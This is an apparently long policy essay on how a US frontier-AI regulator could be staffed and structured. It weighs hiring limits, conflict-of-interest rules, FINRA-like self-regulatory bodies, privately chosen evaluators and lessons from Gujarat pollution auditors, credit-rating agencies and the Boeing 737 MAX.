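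Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a profession, with stable careers and scholarships for students who agree to work for the government afterwards. The United States already offers such scholarships in cybersecurity, through a program called CyberCorps. In 2025 a federal hiring freeze left some of its graduates unable to find the government jobs their scholarships required, and at risk of having to repay the money. That could discourage students from joining a similar program for AI.

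### Borrowed experts

A regulator needs years to train an engineer, but a company can lend it one within a month. However, an engineer on loan from a developer expects to go back, and will know that her managers can read the test report. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it would be safer for company staff to build testing tools that every evaluator shares. An engineer could still design these tools to avoid testing her employer's weak points, but engineers from other companies could see what she had done.

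The Energy Department's national laboratories are another source of expertise. Contractors run most of them and employ their scientists, so the ordinary federal pay scales don't apply. But the laboratories have fewer people who have trained a frontier model than the developers do, and some do business with those companies. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. A laboratory that depends on a company's models for its research may not judge them impartially.

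Borrowed staff work best alongside permanent staff, because somebody at the regulator has to decide what to ask the laboratory to test and notice if the results are wrong.

### Access, influence and the risk of being fired

Guaranteed access to unreleased models should help a regulator recruit researchers, though it is usually discussed as a way to get better tests. Few good researchers will take a pay cut to study a model that everyone else can already use. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under nondisclosure agreements. A statute could give testers the right to see unreleased models, including those a developer uses only internally, and to publish their findings after removing dangerous details.

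In the formula above, access and publication raise b, which is what a tester can achieve by staying, even if she has no power to block a model. The British institute's experience suggests that many experts will accept jobs without that power.

Protection from political dismissal raises p. The American civil service protects its established employees fairly well, but new ones usually serve a year or two of probation, when managers can easily dismiss them. In February 2025 the Trump administration fired more than 20,000 probationary employees, though courts later ordered agencies to reinstate many of them. Nearly everyone at a new AI regulator would be on probation at first, so a president who disliked the agency could fire almost all its staff in its first year without changing the statute.

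A rule that the government's personnel office finalized in February 2026 could also affect established staff. It creates a category, Schedule Policy/Career, for career employees whose work influences policy, and removes most of their protection against dismissal. The office expected it to cover about 50,000 jobs. Supporters say that presidents need to be able to remove officials who resist their policies. But Gailmard and Patty argue that experts need both job security and influence over policy, and the rule takes job security from officials who have that influence.

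Congress could exempt the regulator's technical staff from that category and shorten their probation. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* probably wouldn't prevent this, because it concerned the heads of an agency with power to make and enforce rules, and an engineer who runs tests has no such power. The exemption should not cover the officials who decide how to respond to the results, because voters have a better claim to control over those decisions than over whether a test found a flaw.

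### How conflict rules shrink the pool

Conflict-of-interest rules make it harder for a regulator to hire frontier engineers. It is a crime for federal employees to knowingly work on a matter that affects their own financial interests, including shares in a company they are testing. Many frontier engineers hold most of their wealth in such shares. An official who has to sell can often postpone the capital gains tax, but someone with shares in a private company may be able to sell them only when the company arranges a sale. Until then, they can't do the parts of the job that affect that company.

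Rules about former employers exclude more people. If the regulator barred staff from testing models made by any company they had worked for, Burns could have tested Google's models but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Such a rule would have been a bigger problem for him as director, because a director can't easily stay out of decisions about two of the three leading developers.

Hiring restrictions that look mild individually can together exclude most of the qualified candidates. Suppose 1,000 people in the United States could test a frontier model well. If half are citizens, a tenth of those would accept government pay, and half of those could sell their shares in time, the regulator has 25 candidates. Excluding everyone who recently worked in the industry might leave it with five.

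The rules are still needed, since the study of patent examiners described earlier found favoritism toward future employers. The regulator can keep them narrow by applying them to particular companies and ensuring that no company's former staff dominate the team. With 12 testers, four from each of the three leading developers, eight could always test any one company's model. That arrangement would fail if most recruits came from the same developer, or if many had worked for two.

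Universities and nonprofit evaluators are places where the regulator could find staff who would not have to sell shares in developers, but it would need to ask about their other ties to those companies, including any early access to models.

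## Would a private body under government supervision do better?

Many of an agency's hiring problems come from being part of the government. A private body could pay a top engineer a million dollars a year, and a federal hiring freeze would not affect it. Congress can leave much of a regulator's work to a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. Most 2026 proposals for an AI SRO copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

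### How FINRA works

A brokerage that deals with the public must belong to an association registered with the SEC, and FINRA is the only one. It has more than 3,000 member firms, and any firm it expels can no longer deal with the public. Members fund FINRA through fees, and they also pay any fines it imposes. Because revenue from fines could tempt FINRA to impose more of them, FINRA accounts for that money separately from its operating budget and restricts its use (FINRA 2026).

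FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, Thomas reports. Member firms elect some of the industry governors. In summer 2026, for example, FINRA (2026) held an election for one small-firm governor and one large-firm governor. The board appoints the public governors from a nominating committee's list. Governors serve three-year terms and can serve no more than two in a row, according to FINRA.

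FINRA writes its own rules but must file them with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. On January 22, 2026, it filed changes to two rules on how brokers help companies raise money, and the SEC issued its notice five days later (SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026)). After publication, the SEC normally has 45 days to approve a rule, reject it or open a longer review, and at most 240 days in all. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's existing rules.

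FINRA's examiners inspect the firms. If a firm disputes a charge, a FINRA panel hears the case. The firm can then appeal to a second FINRA body, to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA is fast partly because it has fewer procedural duties than a government agency. The Administrative Procedure Act and the Freedom of Information Act do not apply to it. Courts have generally refused to treat it as part of the government, so a broker who declines to answer its questions usually cannot rely on the constitutional right against self-incrimination. A developer that wanted written reasons and open procedures after the export-control letter of June 2026 might get less of both from a private body than from an agency, unless the statute required them.

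FINRA's record as a regulator is mixed. Between 2003 and 2005, its predecessor received credible warnings from at least five sources that the financier Allen Stanford was selling fraudulent certificates of deposit. It did not stop him, and the fraud grew to about $7 billion before collapsing in 2009. But the SEC, a public regulator, did no better, even though its examiners had suspected him since 1997.

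### The AI version, from white paper to accord

Thomas proposed an SRO for AI in April 2026. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation. Google's white paper used the FINRA structure under the name "FARO". Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave his own version on July 14 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government, with a board that includes independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. It would set benchmarks, and any model that passed them would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from. Developers would at first share such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could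 be deployed in the United States. The body would first design tests with the developers and later write secret ones, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

The chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised the plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release from its first day. The bill that Anthropic circulated in October was much weaker, since the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge before blocking a release.

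Within days of the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent body that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan but Trump had not seen it. Wall Street firms, which feared AI-assisted hacking, would help set the standards alongside the developers. Nobody had settled who would pay or what the SEC would do. David Sacks, who still advised Trump on technology, complained that week that America was "tying itself in knots" over government approval of models.

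Officials drafted an executive order to create the SRO. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had stalled by August.

The companies carried on without it, and on September 15 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had just accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In a post quoted by The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wrote that the dispute is over who writes the rules.

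His complaint has some merit. Hassabis suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies. A slowdown might be the right response to a dangerous model, but antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. Thomas proposes that Congress write an exception for safety work. Without one, the body would be taking a large legal risk.

At the end of September the White House and six companies instead signed the voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Each company hires its own auditor and sets up a board committee to read the reports. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote Trump telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," but the accord does not make the companies inspect one another. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in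 *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line in the accord saying that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law.

Stock exchanges are SROs too, so the SEC can make their listing rules binding on the companies that list there. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small exchange, has asked the SEC to approve rules that would require listed companies to have a yearly independent examination of their AI safeguards and report publicly on them (Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026)). A developer that disliked the rules could list its shares on a different exchange.

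### Thomas's design

Thomas's proposal is the most detailed. Every frontier developer would have to obey the SRO's rules, including foreign companies, which would get no vote. An agency built around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, would supervise the SRO, and a levy on computing power would provide the funding. The supervisor would decide which companies count as frontier developers, because existing members would be tempted to choose a definition that favors them. Hassabis leaves that decision to the standards body.

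Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors together, so no company would own a seat. Terms would last more than four years and end at different times, and only the board could remove a member.

A new independent governor would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but this rule gives the industry a veto. On a board with ten industry governors, five could block every candidate known for strictness, and after a few rounds of appointments the independent seats would be held by people the developers were comfortable with. It would be safer to give each side a fixed number of objections.

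Thomas expects a private body to write only the rules it has to. He would therefore let the supervisor order a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the body's response was inadequate. This combines two existing arrangements. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can order the private body that sets standards for the electricity grid to address a subject, and the SEC can change FINRA's rules directly.

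The SRO's staff would examine how developers train, test and monitor their models, including models used only internally. A developer could contest a finding before the SRO, then appeal to the supervisor and to a court. The supervisor could also enforce the rules itself and would handle suspensions and large fines.

Thomas thinks developers will want the rules enforced because each will want its rivals scrutinized. That may be right, but a handful of companies that deal with each other constantly could also learn not to press for enforcement against each other. FINRA has thousands of members and can expel one without most customers noticing. An AI body might have only five members, and expelling one could cut off hundreds of millions of users. Developers would find it hard to believe that the body would expel them, so the deterrent would have to come from the government supervisor.

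He concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including high pay, industry money and faster procedures. He doubts that it would, because Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million. But after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, Congress created a halfway model, a nonprofit board that oversees company auditors. The SEC appoints the board's members, who have earned several times a cabinet secretary's salary.

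### Objections to the FINRA model

Nguyen and colleagues accept that a FINRA-like body could be reasonable, but they think its success depends on questions the proposals leave open, including independence. The public majority on FINRA's board is supposed to keep the industry from running it, but they warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities.

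Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA sought a more abrupt change in November 2026, asking the SEC to let the industry hold a majority of one or two seats. The public would hold between five of twelve seats and nine of nineteen, not counting the chief executive. The public majority dates from 1996, when the SEC found that Nasdaq traders had gained undue influence over FINRA's predecessor, which owned the Nasdaq stock market and was supposed to police it. FINRA replies that its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006, that professional staff control enforcement, and that the audit committee would keep its public majority.

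The SEC may refuse, and FINRA's argument about Nasdaq is fair. But Thomas cites FINRA's public majority as a precedent for his own board, and FINRA no longer wants that majority. An AI statute could fix the ratio of seats, so that changing it would require a vote in Congress rather than one agency's approval.

Testing frontier AI can produce findings that a foreign spy service would want, such as evidence that a model can break into power stations. FINRA never had this problem with its examinations of brokerages. Nguyen and colleagues would let a small group of intelligence officials inform the design of tests without writing them. They would also report results at three levels, with ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for the government. If officials settle these rules only after the first alarming result, they will be inclined to classify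 everything.

The science of testing is also unsettled. A certificate for one version of a model may mean little after an update, so the proposal would have the body certify a developer's testing process and keep monitoring it. The proposal also includes seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, since the EU and Japan have little reason to trust a body funded by American companies. These seats would help with trust, but each one would make it harder to keep test results secret.

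Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, is more skeptical of the whole model. *Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of financial crises that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

### How much power can Congress give a private body?

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot hand its lawmaking power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Congress then passed a new law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that law in 1940, and courts have since allowed private bodies to help regulate as long as the government stays in charge.

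Courts have not settled how much control the government must have over a private regulator. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the private authority that Congress had created to regulate horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. In 2024 the same court accepted the authority's rulemaking but objected to its enforcement, because it could investigate and punish people without the FTC's involvement. Two other appeals courts disagreed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told all three to reconsider.

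FINRA has faced the same challenge. In April 2023 it moved to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, through a fast procedure that would have let the expulsion take effect before the SEC looked at the case. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that this was probably unconstitutional and barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges let FINRA's own hearing continue and did not rule on the organization's structure as a whole. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

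For frontier AI, the Alpine decision matters most in an emergency. If an SRO ordered a developer to withdraw a model immediately, before any government review, the order would face the same objection, so the supervisor would have to issue it instead. The private body could write tests quickly, but the power to stop a model would remain with officials whom the president can fire.

One of Thomas's main arguments is that the SRO's board would be independent even after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because a president cannot dismiss the directors of a private body. The doctrine weakens this argument because it requires a supervisor who can reject the board's rules and probably rewrite them, and that supervisor works for the president. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor can make changes, require the supervisor to give reasons, and let courts review disputes. Each limit would help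 protect the board from a hostile president, but it would also give challengers another reason to argue that the government is not in charge.

The board of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) would protect the public against neglect better than it would protect companies against abuse. If a president lost interest in AI safety, the SRO could keep examining developers with its own staff and income, at least until its government supervisor refused to approve its budget. If a president wanted to punish one developer, the board could decline to help, but the supervisor could bring the case itself.

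Congress would also have to keep the body truly private. The Supreme Court held in 1995 that Amtrak was part of the government for some constitutional purposes, because Congress had created it by special law to serve public goals and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A court that took the same view of an AI SRO might let the president fire its board. Thomas suggests that the statute could name the first independent governors. Doing this once is probably safe, but giving the government permanent power to choose most of the board would be much riskier.

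Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, has written a paper on whether a FINRA for AI would survive these challenges. He begins with the practical case for one, that the government's existing systems are poorly suited to detecting frontier risks or judging developers' safeguards (Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026)).

### Evaluators that judge but do not write the rules

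Independent verification organizations (IVOs), the licensed private evaluators in the Obernolte-Trahan bill, avoid some of the constitutional problems because Congress or an agency still writes the requirements and the regulator decides how to respond to an evaluator's report.

Supporters hope that evaluators will compete to invent better tests. An agency that hired its own testers would have one set of methods, while five evaluators might have five, and the regulator could see which of them caught the most problems.

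An evaluator may still, in effect, make rules. If the law requires only "adequate" safeguards, whoever judges adequacy decides how much safety the public gets. Evaluators will also compete for customers. Under the July FRONTIER Act, each developer hires its own evaluator and may prefer the one that finds the fewest problems.

Suppose an honest report would lose the evaluator a contract worth $20 million in profit, and the regulator would catch a false report 10 percent of the time. An evaluator that cares only about money will tell the truth if the penalty, F, is large enough that:

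0.1 × F > $20 million

So the penalty, F, has to exceed $200 million, which few evaluators could pay. An evaluator worth only $50 million can lose no more than that, however large the official fine, so the regulator would have to catch 40 percent of false reports to deter it. Losing a license counts as part of the penalty, because the evaluator would lose its other clients too. But only a few developers will be buying evaluations, so an evaluator may have just one or two clients and little other business to lose.

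If somebody other than the developer chooses the evaluator, an honest report no longer puts the $20 million at risk. If careful testing costs $2 million more than careless testing, a penalty above $20 million is enough to deter careless testing. If the regulator reimburses the extra cost, almost any penalty is enough. Changing who chooses the evaluator therefore does more to keep evaluators honest than any fine Congress is likely to pass, although a developer could still offer them bribes or future jobs.

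### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Four economists tested this idea on factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required many polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions several times a year and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, who published their results in 2013, worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years. They picked about half at random and changed the rules for them in four ways:

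- The plant no longer chose its auditor, who came by random assignment.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- A separate team went back to a random sample of the plants and measured again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors 80 percent less likely to report that a plant was within the limits when it was not. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better auditors alone don't explain the difference.

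The plants' pollution also fell, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk because the regulator could close them.

This is the strongest evidence available on how to organize IVOs, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. But the researchers made all four changes at once, so the effect of each is unknown. The central pool, for example, might have achieved little without the second measurements.

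AI also differs from the Gujarat case in several ways. A second team measuring the same chimney can get nearly the same number, but two competent evaluators may disagree in good faith about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while a draw among four or five AI evaluators would sometimes pick one with a conflict of interest. Every evaluator in the draw would need secure facilities and some access to each developer's secrets, which would give spies more targets. A regulator could still copy most of the design by drawing evaluators from a licensed list, paying them from an assessment and having CAISI repeat a sample of their tests.

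### Credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Credit-rating agencies show that raters can become more generous when the companies they rate choose and pay them. The agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors paid for these grades until the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. They found that Moody's ratings were higher while it alone charged issuers, and that Standard & Poor's ratings rose to match after it began charging them too.

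The damage became obvious with mortgage bonds. A few banks put together most of these securities and could take their business to whichever rating agency was most generous. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis reported that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and that it later downgraded 83 percent of them. The failure was partly honest error, because Moody's models assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country.

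In May 2010, soon after the financial crisis, the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind. House and Senate negotiators replaced the requirement with a study, and the SEC did not adopt the plan, so issuers continued to choose their own rating agencies.

Boeing did much of the checking of the 737 MAX itself. The FAA had long let some employees of aircraft makers approve designs on its behalf, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Boeing paid and supervised the employees who did this work, and in an internal survey that year, 39 percent of respondents reported potential undue pressure.

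Late in development, Boeing gave more power to software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Key FAA engineers did not know about the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software.

The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do everything itself. Congress let the FAA keep delegating work to companies, but required it to approve the individual employees who do that work and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. An AI regulator that is short of engineers will face the same pressure to accept a developer's own tests. It could also delegate with limits, accepting some of the developer's tests but running its own on whatever has changed most since the last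 model.

The table compares these arrangements with the accord of 2026.

| Checker | Who chose it | Who paid it | Who looked at its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old rules | The plant | The plant | The regulator, with few measurements of its own |
| Gujarat auditors, new rules | Random draw | A central pool | A second team, at a random sample of plants |
| Credit raters before 2008 | The issuer | The issuer | Investors, often after the loss |
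| Boeing's delegated employees | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA, where it kept the work |
| Auditors under the 2026 accord | The developer | The developer | A committee of the developer's board |

### Is private regulation faster?

Speed is the main argument for a private body. Thomas thinks insiders can write rules faster and more expertly than officials can, and Hassabis wants the tests updated about every quarter. An agency that has to analyze costs, publish a proposal and answer comments could not keep that pace.

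The electricity grid offers some evidence that a supervised private body can write rules quickly. In April 2013 gunmen shot out 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. No binding standard required utilities to protect their sites against such an attack. In March 2014 FERC gave the grid's private standards body 90 days to write one. It took 77, and FERC approved the standard that November. OSHA, by comparison, has typically needed more than three years to finalize a standard after publishing a proposal. But the private body had produced no binding standard in the nearly eleven months between the attack and FERC's order.

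Setting up a private body also takes time. Congress created the horse-racing authority in December 2020, and its first rules took effect in July 2022. An AI version would need a statute, a board, a supervisor and secure buildings before its tests could have legal effect. Thomas suggests that the president could start sooner by sponsoring a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can shield such agreements from antitrust suits. The government could then limit its AI purchases to companies that followed the resulting standards.

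The most encouraging case is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities set up nine months after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect each other's plants. The utilities knew that another accident anywhere could close all their plants, and frontier developers may have a similar fear. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, credits it with improving safety. Yet the institute spent years warning the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found operators asleep on duty and shut the plant. The institute then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the top executives left.

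Private bodies can also move quickly in the wrong direction. The rating agencies kept up easily with new kinds of mortgage security, because each brought in fees, but were much slower to admit that the old ratings were wrong. Under the September accord, the six companies took about nine weeks to agree on deadlines but, as Stan points out, set none for the auditors to finish their work.
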